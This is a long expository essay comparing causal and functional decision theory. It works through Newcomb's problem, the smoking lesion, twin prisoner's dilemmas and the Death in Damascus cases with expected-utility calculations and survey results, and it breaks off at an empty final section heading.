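# Causal versus functional decision theory: intuitive plausibility, impossible suppositions and finding the dependence structure

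## What do causal and functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are rival accounts of how a rational agent chooses. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. According to CDT, a rational agent picks the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. According to FDT, it picks the output of its decision algorithm that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. This can include what other copies of the algorithm do, and forecasts that somebody made by working out what the algorithm would do.

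For most everyday choices, the two theories recommend the same act. They differ when the agent deals with a predictor (anyone or anything that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast) or with another agent that reasons just as it does. CDT was developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish it from an older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), which says that a rational agent picks the act it would most like to learn it had taken. The first papers on FDT date from 2017.

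### What "if I do this" means

An act's expected utility is a weighted average. The agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much it values that outcome (the outcome's utility), multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and adds up. The catch is which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also wasted effort if he is going to fail it, and who therefore doesn't study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. What the sum needs is the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act:

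EU(a) = Σ P(outcome if a) × U(outcome)

CDT, EDT and FDT all accept this formula. Their quarrel is over the "if".

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe the disagreement between the theories as one about how an agent should alter its model of the world. For each option, the agent changes the model to represent how things would be if it took that option. They call the result a "hypothetical" and compare it to notes on scratch paper, since the agent uses it to calculate and needn't believe it. The agent then takes the option with the best hypothetical. A decision theory therefore has to specify which parts of the model change with the option and which stay fixed.

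In their simplest example, which has no predictor, an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you *learned* that she had picked up the $1, you would guess that she had a good reason (maybe a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000). But if she *had picked up* the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. EDT evaluates options in the first way, by treating the act as news. CDT and FDT both reject that and ask what would be true if the agent acted differently.

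The two theories then disagree about what "acted differently" covers. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where an early forerunner of FDT appeared, illustrate the difference with Lee Harvey Oswald. Under CDT, we change the physical events of that day so that Oswald doesn't fire, and let physics run on from there. Under FDT, we suppose that Oswald's algorithm outputs "don't shoot" everywhere it runs, and make the rest of the universe fit. Kennedy lives longer either way. The two methods give different answers only when something else in the world tracks the algorithm, such as a model of Oswald, and as far as anyone knows nobody was running one.

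### Newcomb's problem

The standard case where something does track the algorithm is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor has left, and the agent can't see the forecast.

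| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat the dollars as utilities. EDT's answer is quick to compute. Given the news that the agent one-boxed, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 at this point, which is a slip.) Given the news that it two-boxed, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, provided the agent didn't start out certain of what it would do. In symbols, where V is the value of the outcome, ACT the agent's act and OBS what it has observed, EDT picks the act *a* that maximises

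E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

which is an ordinary conditional expectation.

### CDT: setting the act

Probabilities alone don't distinguish what an act causes from what merely goes along with it. CDT usually gets this information from a causal graph, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to their direct effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains that each variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes, plus a term for all the influences that the model leaves out. To intervene on a variable, you replace its equation with a constant and recompute the other variables. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable, so only the variables downstream of it can change in response. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do" for this operation.

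In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two is at the top. Arrows run from it to the act and to the prediction, since the predictor bases the prediction on it. A separate variable, for whether the predictor gets it right this time, also has an arrow to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and those contents both have arrows to the payoff. There is no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first.

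CDT picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets ACT to "one box", which cuts the arrow from the predisposition. Nothing now connects the act to the prediction. So whatever probability the agent gave to the box being full, call it *p*, it must use that same *p* when it evaluates two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 at every value of *p*, so the agent doesn't even need to know what *p* is. CDT recommends two-boxing. (A predictor who can follow this paragraph will of course have left the box empty.)

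### FDT: setting the function

FDT relies on *subjunctive dependence*, which is broader than causal dependence. Two systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. The calculators' shared history isn't needed to explain this, since you would expect the same agreement from a calculator that aliens had built at the far end of the universe after discovering arithmetic for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat both displays as depending on the sum.

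Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display causally and also subjunctively, because the note would have been different if the display had been. A coincidence does not create subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris is pink and one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

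On this view, a good predictor is like the second calculator. She forecasts the agent's choice by building some representation of how the agent decides, such as a mental model, notes or a simulation, and using it to work out what the agent will choose. The choice and the forecast then depend on the same function, much as the two calculators' displays depend on the same sum. Her errors weaken the connection between choice and forecast but don't remove it, and a faulty circuit in a calculator would have the same effect on the connection between the displays.

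FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem puts this in. Where the causal graph had the agent's predisposition, the new graph has a variable for the output of the agent's decision function. Arrows run from that variable to the act and to the prediction, and the rest is as before. Such a diagram is a subjunctive dependence graph: a causal graph extended with variables for the outputs of algorithms. The shape has hardly changed. What has changed is the place where the agent makes its cut. FDT picks the output *a* that maximises

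E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph and x for what it has observed. The variable FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of the FDT procedure on those inputs. The formula refers to itself, since the agent's model contains a variable for the output of the computation the agent is carrying out. This self-reference isn't a problem, because the agent can name the variable without knowing its value, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

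FDT instead recommends one-boxing. Setting the function's output to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" makes the agent take both and leaves the opaque box 1% likely to be full, for an expected payoff of $11,000. FDT would recommend one-boxing even with a far worse predictor. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 50.05%.

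These numbers are the same as EDT's, but FDT reaches them by different reasoning. An agent who follows FDT need not think that its choice sends a signal back in time. It thinks it would be a mistake to imagine its act changing while a good forecast of that act stays the same, much as it would be a mistake to imagine one working calculator giving a new answer to 6288 + 1048 while another still gives the old one.

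FDT's calculation is simple once we assume that the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, challenges that assumption. He describes a predictor that anyone could build today, which sorts people into categories and predicts from how earlier people in the same category chose. It can be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem to arise, but it contains no model of the agent's reasoning. Neal suggests that FDT may recommend two-boxing here, in which case it has no claim to do better than CDT in this version. Or perhaps the agent should imagine the earlier people choosing differently along with it, which he finds extravagant. Yudkowsky and Soares's figures apply to a predictor that is assumed to model the agent accurately.

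### The variable and the observations

The formulas for CDT and FDT differ in two ways. One is the variable that the agent sets. In CDT, the agent sets a physical fact, what its body does on this occasion, while in FDT it sets a logical fact, what a certain function outputs for a certain input.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the contrast by treating you and your twin as two programs with identical source code. You could imagine changing how the code compiles only on your own machine, in which case your twin would carry on as before. An agent who follows FDT instead imagines changing how the code compiles everywhere, so its twin changes too.

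The other difference is how the agent uses observations. In CDT's formula, x comes after the bar as something given, so the agent updates its probabilities on what it has seen and then evaluates acts in the world as it now believes it to be. In FDT's formula, x is part of the variable's name. The agent doesn't update before asking which output *on the input x* would have the best results overall, including in situations where it never sees x.

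CDT and FDT treat observations differently, but this usually doesn't affect the choice. Suppose you see rain and wonder whether to take an umbrella. Under CDT, you take it for granted that it is raining. Under FDT, you choose the best response to seeing rain, but still include sunny days when you calculate expected utility. What you would do on seeing rain has no effect on the sunny days, so they add the same amount to both options, and taking the umbrella is better under both theories. The difference matters only if what you see depends on what you would do on seeing it.

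MacDermott and colleagues call this feature "updatelessness", and treat FDT as choosing a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Yudkowsky and Soares say they too prefer the version with policies, and use the simpler formula because, so far as they can tell, the distinction matters only in some problems with several agents. An agent could adopt one of the changes without the other. In the graphs that MacDermott and colleagues draw, the prediction depends causally on the agent's decision rule, so a version of CDT that chose rules without updating would also one-box. It would still defect against a twin with the same source code, because its choice of rule has no physical effect on the twin. The twin case can therefore show whether an agent needs the logical variable, which Newcomb's problem alone can't.

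### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT agree about Newcomb's problem, but they can be separated by a case in which an act is a bad sign and nobody is predicting anything. David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", that is, of choosing acts because they are good signs even when they do no good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, since FDT gives the same verdict there.

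The traditional example is the smoking lesion. An agent must decide whether to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Sjölander calls this a standard example of confounding, in which a common cause makes two things correlate although neither causes the other.

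Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed in 1978 that one can relabel the probabilities for Newcomb's problem. "One box" becomes "refrain", "both boxes" becomes "smoke", and the full box becomes survival. EDT therefore gives the same expected values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and recommends refraining. CDT's graph is also the same, with no arrow from the act to the cancer, so CDT rates smoking as better by $1,000.

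FDT's earlier graph doesn't apply here, because a lesion doesn't compute what the agent will decide. The function's output has an arrow to the act but none to the cancer. However, the lesion alters what the agent wants, and the agent can't tell whether it has the lesion, so it can't tell whether it is running a function with a taste for smoking or one without. If an agent has the lesion and assigns probability *p* to having it, setting the output of its function to "smoke" changes its act only if it is running that function. The expected advantage of smoking is therefore *p* × $1,000 rather than the full $1,000. This is still positive, so FDT recommends smoking.

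Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that predictors and lesions call for different treatment even by CDT's own standards. An agent who follows CDT will accept an offer to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, because the commitment causes the box to be full. It will decline an offer to bind itself to not smoking before the cancer spreads, because that commitment does nothing for its health.

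Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and urge philosophers to drop it. The problem requires an agent who doesn't know its own desires. If the agent could feel its craving, it would already have evidence that it has the lesion. Smoking would add no further evidence, so EDT would permit it to smoke. (Philosophers call this the tickle defence.) The correlation is also hard to sustain. If everyone in a population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. Sjölander, who considers the case fairly uncontroversial and uses it as his running example, encounters a similar difficulty. Unless the lesion affects people's decision theory or their beliefs, it can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

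FDT and EDT also disagree in another case from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip the choice, after which the agent needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an agent who follows EDT already expects, almost certainly, to take the $1, then learning that it took the $100 would mean that a ray had struck, for a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, as it expected. CDT and FDT both recommend the $100. The case requires that odd expectation, but it doesn't require an agent who is ignorant of its own desires.

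All this makes it possible to state when the three theories agree. They agree if every correlation between the act and the rest of the world is one that the act causes, leaving aside the act's own tie to the function that produces it. Then

E(V | ACT = a) = E(V | do(ACT = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

and it doesn't matter which of them the agent maximises. The student with the exam is in that position. MacDermott and colleagues call a problem "Newcomblike" when the act is evidence about the world beyond what it causes, and EDT and CDT can come apart only in problems of that sort. CDT and FDT agree more widely, and as Neal observes, they don't differ when the function has only one relevant instance. That is why they stand together on the lesion.

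### Where the theories come from

Robert Stalnaker suggested the central idea of CDT in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He proposed computing expected utility from the probabilities of statements of the form "if I did this, that would happen", which makes two-boxing the best choice. Gibbard and Harper developed the suggestion in 1978, distinguishing an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting what the agent wants. Brian Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981) formulated CDT without these conditionals. In their versions, the agent lists the possible states of the world that it cannot influence, evaluates each act in every state, and averages the results. In 1999, James Joyce proved a general theorem about when preferences fit an expected utility formula. The theorem applies to both CDT and EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares borrow it for FDT.

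FDT developed mostly from ideas published online. Its nearest forerunners are the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2009, in which an agent chooses the best policy without first conditioning on what it has observed, and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares also credit several philosophers with similar ideas, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, presented FDT as its proposal for a general-purpose decision theory in *New paper* (2017). That announcement was for *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which a philosophy journal published three years later (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

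### What FDT still lacks

Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) concede two gaps in it. The first is that FDT requires an agent to reason from impossible suppositions. A function that outputs "one box" on a given input does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that the same function outputs something else on the same input, which is impossible. A conditional with an impossible supposition is called a counterpossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory (CDT), though they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

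Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT would ideally have an operator that took any logical sentence and returned the world as it would be if the sentence were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume instead that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its function, and reuse Pearl's "do". That yields a usable formula but leaves open where the graph comes from. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows in a causal graph from observation and experiment. No such method exists for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent who follows FDT could find out what it needs to know.

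## Which theory's advice is more plausible when the prediction is hidden?

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice to take both boxes is intuitively appealing. By the time you choose, the predictor has left, and nothing you do can change whether the million is in the opaque box. Leaving the $1,000 behind would only make you $1,000 poorer than you could have been. Choosing an act for any reason other than its effects seems bizarre, a bit like opening an umbrella to make it rain.

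The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames this as a contrast between efficacious acts, which help to produce a good outcome, and auspicious acts, which are signs of one. When the two conflict, a rational agent chooses the efficacious act. FDT is largely consistent with this, since both it and CDT imply that nobody in the lesion case should give up smoking for the sake of good news. FDT looks odd on a narrower point, because it treats the forecast as depending on the choice even though the choice has no physical effect on the forecast.

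### The dominance argument

The dominance argument for CDT is close to a proof. One act dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whichever forecast the predictor made, so you don't need to know the forecast. This is true however accurate the predictor is. The encyclopedia's article maintains that even if she never errs, an agent who takes one box and gets the million would have done even better by taking both.

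But dominance is a safe guide only when the states don't depend on the act. The student who wouldn't study for his exam also found one option better in every state, and overlooked that the state depended on his choice. The argument for two-boxing therefore needs the premise that the forecast doesn't depend on the choice. Causal decision theorists accept this premise because the choice doesn't cause the forecast. Functional decision theorists reject it because they think the choice and the forecast both depend on one function.

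Yudkowsky and Soares reply along these lines, using their calculator example. They argue that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, because each holds fixed whatever it treats as independent of the act. If so, an appeal to dominance just restates CDT.

Their illustration for EDT is loose. They let refraining from smoking "dominate" because it has the higher conditional expected value, which is a comparison of averages rather than of states. FDT's version is easy to work out properly, though. In FDT's graph, the forecast varies with the output of the function, and what stays fixed is whether the predictor gets it right this time:

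| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates here. One-boxing is better in the first column and two-boxing in the second, so the agent has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. FDT therefore removes the dominance argument for two-boxing, but it gives one-boxing a dominance argument only if the predictor is infallible, because the second column then drops out.

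The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the same table and draws the opposite conclusion. It holds that dominance settles a decision if it applies under at least one accurate representation of the problem, as it does when the columns are the two possible forecasts. But the student's table, with columns for passing and failing, was accurate too. Dominance reasoning is sound only if the table's columns are independent of the act in the sense that matters for choice, and the two sides disagree about which sense that is.

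Schwarz (2018), who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises a different objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, this one about English. Suppose the box is a normal box that is in fact empty, nothing you can do affects its contents, and the predictor has been wrong before. By the ordinary rules of English, if you took that box and left the other, you would get an empty box. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as maintaining that you would find a million in it. His boxes are transparent, but the objection also applies when you can't see inside. How well one-boxers do in the long run doesn't affect what the conditional means.

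Schwarz concedes that when the predictor is highly reliable, a "backtracking" reading can become available, in which we reason from the supposed act to what must have come before it. On this reading, if you took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would get the million. But the other reading remains available, and it is more natural when the predictor is less reliable. He advises FDT's defenders to stop making claims about what would happen if you took one box, and instead to tell the agent openly to suppose that FDT outputs "one box".

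FDT's formula already does that, so the complaint doesn't change what FDT recommends, but it does make the theory somewhat less plausible. People ordinarily decide by asking "What would happen if I did this?", and CDT answers that question as it is most naturally read. Defenders of FDT need a reason to ask a different question. The comparison with calculators gives them one, and it is most persuasive when the predictor almost never errs, which is also when the backtracking reading comes easily to English speakers.

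### What people say they would do

Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students in the 1960s. Almost everyone found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was "just being silly" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*).

Professional philosophers haven't converged since. In a 2009 poll by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 292 of 931 respondents (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 198 (21.3%) towards one, and 441 (47.4%) gave some other response, according to its *Preliminary Survey results*. For the 2020 poll, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 39.03% for two boxes, 31.19% for one box and 30.81% for "other", among 1,071 people who could endorse more than one answer. Those figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. PhilPapers warns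 against comparing the two polls directly, since the populations and counting rules differ. It measures change separately, by comparing similar departments or the same people.

Specialists are much less divided. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the later poll down by field. Of 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. That could be because the case for two-boxing looks better the longer one studies it, or because people who already find CDT congenial are the ones who take up decision theory. The poll results don't show which explanation is right, and the polls didn't record whether one-boxers' reasons were EDT's or FDT's.

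Among people without philosophical training, the results depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an anonymised manuscript, reviews three older sets of answers and adds two experiments. The first set came from *Scientific American* readers, who wrote in after Martin Gardner's column set out an argument for each side. The second came from a controlled study that MacCrimmon and Larsson ran in 1979 with only 19 people. The third came from a 1992 study by Shafir and Tversky, who made the predictor a computer program that worked from a database. They did this to try to rule out the idea that the choice could affect the earlier prediction.

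| Who chose | Number | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Manuscript's first experiment | 99 | 84.8% |
| Manuscript's second experiment | 92 | 33.7% |

Both new experiments used a game show. A host offers you $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without error has already predicted whether you will take it. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million is already in your bank account. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment 84 of 99 people refused, but in the second 61 of 92 took the money.

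The experimenters had made three changes for the second group. They added a sentence saying that the machine gathers its information before the show. They recruited through a different website. They also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and included cases in which the machine is wrong, whereas the first group had been asked only about cases in which it is right. The experimenters suspect that the questions had the most effect, because Shafir and Tversky had also tried to exclude backward causation and still found that a majority chose one box. They think people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and that thinking about cases in which the machine is wrong stops them from doing this.

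That may be right. But the extra questions could have nudged people towards taking two boxes, by making them dwell on outcomes that the story almost rules out. The experimenters also excluded over 70% of participants in each study, mostly people who failed attention checks or got comprehension questions wrong. Small changes in presentation can turn 85% into 34%, so lay intuition about Newcomb's problem doesn't support either theory very much.

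One result does bear on how causal decision theorists explain the appeal of one-boxing. Joyce thinks people feel torn because taking one box would be good news about themselves, while taking both is the better choice. If so, a reflective two-boxer who woke up unable to remember her decision should hope to learn that she had taken one box, since she would then almost certainly be rich. The experimenters put this to their participants. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the money. Whatever led them to CDT's answer, it probably wasn't the distinction between news and efficacy. (This doesn't show that the distinction is a bad one, only that it isn't what moves most people.)

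### The twin in the next room

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's act in place of a predictor's forecast, and David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

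A CDT agent defects because its act has no effect on the twin and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. An FDT agent asks what the reasoning that it and its twin are both carrying out should conclude. If that reasoning concludes "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets the million, so the agent cooperates.

FDT's verdict seems easier to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. Nobody has to ask how a predictor works, because the same computation is clearly running in both rooms. Each agent also knows that both will make the same choice, and it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The causal decision theorist still answers that cooperating is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause it.

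In Schwarz's version of the dilemma with a twin, both prisoners serve five years if they both confess and one year if they both keep silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. FDT recommends cooperating by keeping silent, which Schwarz lists among its "insane" recommendations, though he admits, about a similar case, that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He suggests that cooperating may appeal to people because somewhat similar situations came up often in human evolution, which could have produced cooperators by making people care about each other, without changing how they reason.

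Suppose each prisoner cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the twin stays silent, the two sentences total two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. The case stipulates that the prisoners are selfish, but we may not fully take this into account when we judge it intuitively. Schwarz's suggestion would explain why cooperating with a twin sounds more reasonable than one-boxing, where there is no other prisoner to care about.

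### Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares think intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle the debate, so they look for cases with clearer answers. In these cases, the predictor is Death.

The setting comes from an old story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to meet him. In Levinstein and Soares's version, you can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You die if you and Death are in the same city tomorrow, and survival is worth $1,000 to you. Yesterday Death predicted where you would go and chose that city as his destination. He can't change it now, and his predictions are perfect.

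Under FDT, you should stay. If the function outputs "stay", you die in Damascus, which is worth 0. If it outputs "flee", you die in Aleppo and have spent a dollar, which is worth −1.

CDT has more trouble. Let *p* be the probability you give to your staying. Since Death foresees what you do, *p* is also the probability you give to his being in Damascus. CDT holds his location fixed while it varies yours, so

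EU(stay) = (1 − *p*) × 1,000

EU(flee) = *p* × 1,000 − 1

Suppose you are 90% sure that you will stay. Staying is then worth 100 and fleeing 899, so you should flee. But once you expect to flee, you expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Whenever you lean towards one city, you gain a reason to go to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares list some unappealing ways this could end, such as riding to Aleppo while believing that you have stayed in Damascus, or revising your beliefs until Death arrives.

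Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) offer a better one, built on Brian Skyrms's work on deliberation. When you notice that fleeing looks better, that is evidence about what you will do and so about where Death is. You should take it into account before you act. You become somewhat more confident that you will flee, recalculate, and carry on. If you adjust gradually enough, you reach an equilibrium, where a further round of calculation gives you no reason to change your mind. This happens when the two options have the same expected utility:

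(1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000 − 1

which gives *p* = 1,001 / 2,000 = 0.5005. You end up 50.05% confident that you will stay. The surplus over one half is there because fleeing costs a dollar, so Death has to be slightly likelier to be in Damascus before fleeing is as good as staying. Each option is then worth 499.50.

That covers what you should believe, but you still have to choose a city. Joyce permits either one. Arntzenius holds that CDT determines only what you should believe at this point, not which act is rational, a position that Levinstein and Soares find unattractive in a theory meant to guide action. They assume that you toss a mental coin with a 0.5005 chance of landing on "stay", and that Death can foresee the result. An earlier version of their paper defends this assumption on the grounds that Arntzenius and Joyce both allow such a toss, and that someone with accurate beliefs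 about her own conduct would in fact stay about that often. You therefore die every time, and just under half the time you also pay a dollar for the journey.

The reply from equilibrium answers the complaint that CDT leaves you dithering, and Levinstein and Soares think it brings CDT close to the right answer in another unstable case, the Psychopath Button. But it doesn't answer the complaint that CDT permits you to buy a trip you know to be useless. This isn't a large embarrassment, because Joyce also permits you to stay and a dollar isn't much. Gibbard and Harper would add that the case itself is at fault, because whichever city you choose, you would have lived if you had gone to the other.

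A causal decision theorist should worry more about the 499.50. You are certain that you will die, yet you value each option as though you had about an even chance of living.

### Random Coin

Arif Ahmed's 2014 case, which Levinstein and Soares call Random Coin, puts a price on that discrepancy. Travel to Aleppo is now free. You may also pay $1 for a truly random coin and go wherever it sends you. Death can foresee whether you buy the coin, but he can predict how it lands no better than chance. If you don't buy it, he predicts you perfectly, as before.

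Let *d* be the probability that Death is in Damascus. According to CDT, staying is worth (1 − *d*) × 1,000 and fleeing is worth *d* × 1,000. These add up to 1,000, so one of them is always worth at least 500. The coin gives you an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is, so it is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. CDT therefore advises against buying it, whatever you believe about where Death is. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't change this advice, because each city is then worth exactly 500, a dollar more than the coin.

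You know that you will die without the coin and have a 50% chance of living with it. By CDT's calculation, the coin isn't worth a cent, and Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the causal decision theorist declining it with the words "I'd rather take my chances with certain death." Under FDT, going to either city without the coin is worth 0 and buying the coin is worth 499, so you buy it, and you would do so at any price below $500.

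A causal decision theorist can try the same answer as in Newcomb's problem. Death's location is already fixed, and buying a coin won't change it. The purchase is evidence that your prospects are good, but it doesn't improve them, so you shouldn't pay for it.

This answer is weaker here, because dominance doesn't support it in the same way. The coin is worth 499 whether Death is in Damascus or Aleppo, while staying is worth 0 if he is in Damascus and fleeing is worth 0 if he is in Aleppo. So neither city is better than the coin in both cases. The causal decision theorist needs the free mental coin for that, which CDT values at 500 in both cases if it is fair. But you know that Death can foresee how the mental coin will land, and that using it will get you killed.

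The Stanford Encyclopedia answers Ahmed's objections to CDT in general terms, though it doesn't discuss this case by name. It says the objections rely on controversial assumptions, including one about how to judge a sequence of choices. On a common view, an agent directly controls only its present choice, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. This view may answer objections in which an agent loses money over several steps. It doesn't obviously answer Random Coin, where Levinstein and Soares treat buying the coin and obeying it as a single option among three.

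So the verdict that you should buy the coin holds up well, at least against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend. Levinstein and Soares don't rule out that some other version would recommend buying it. An agent who follows EDT also buys the coin, since buyers live longer, so we need cases like the smoking lesion to distinguish FDT from EDT.

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares wanted a case that would count against every standard version of CDT, so they added a third destination. You may stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Cheating Death is again worth $1,000. But if you die on Olympus, you talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. Dying there is worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500, and surviving there is worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1.

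| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city is better than Olympus in every column, so an agent who follows CDT won't climb, whatever it believes and however long it deliberates. It goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets 0. An agent who follows FDT expects Death to be at whichever destination its function outputs, so it compares 0 for either city with 500 for Olympus, and climbs.

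Death doesn't have to be infallible for FDT to recommend Olympus. If he is right with probability *r* about each option, a city is worth (1 − *r*) × 1,000 under FDT and Olympus is worth 500*r* − (1 − *r*). Olympus is better when *r* is above 1,001 / 1,501, or about two thirds. Levinstein and Soares know of only one version of CDT that departs from CDT's usual verdict, Wolfgang Spohn's unorthodox one, which also recommends one-boxing.

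They regard the case as showing that CDT's picture of what depends on what is "hopelessly impoverished". It certainly rules out the reply from equilibrium, but it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, one option is worse than the alternatives whatever was predicted, yet has the best outcome if the predictor is right. Anyone who takes two boxes has already accepted that a rational agent may knowingly pass up such an option, and can object to the climb as they did to one-boxing, since you would do better in either city wherever Death is. Death on Olympus makes the drawback of that position more vivid, because the agent who refuses to climb gets nothing, but it gives a convinced two-boxer little new reason to switch. Random Coin is harder for the causal decision theorist to explain away, because neither city beats the coin wherever Death has gone.

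## Which theory's advice is more plausible when the agent has seen the result of the prediction?

In Newcomb's problem and the cases with Death, you choose without knowing what the predictor forecast. The causal decision theorist points out that the money is either there or it isn't. If you could look before choosing, you would see which, and following FDT would sometimes mean giving up a gain you could plainly take.

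### Two full boxes

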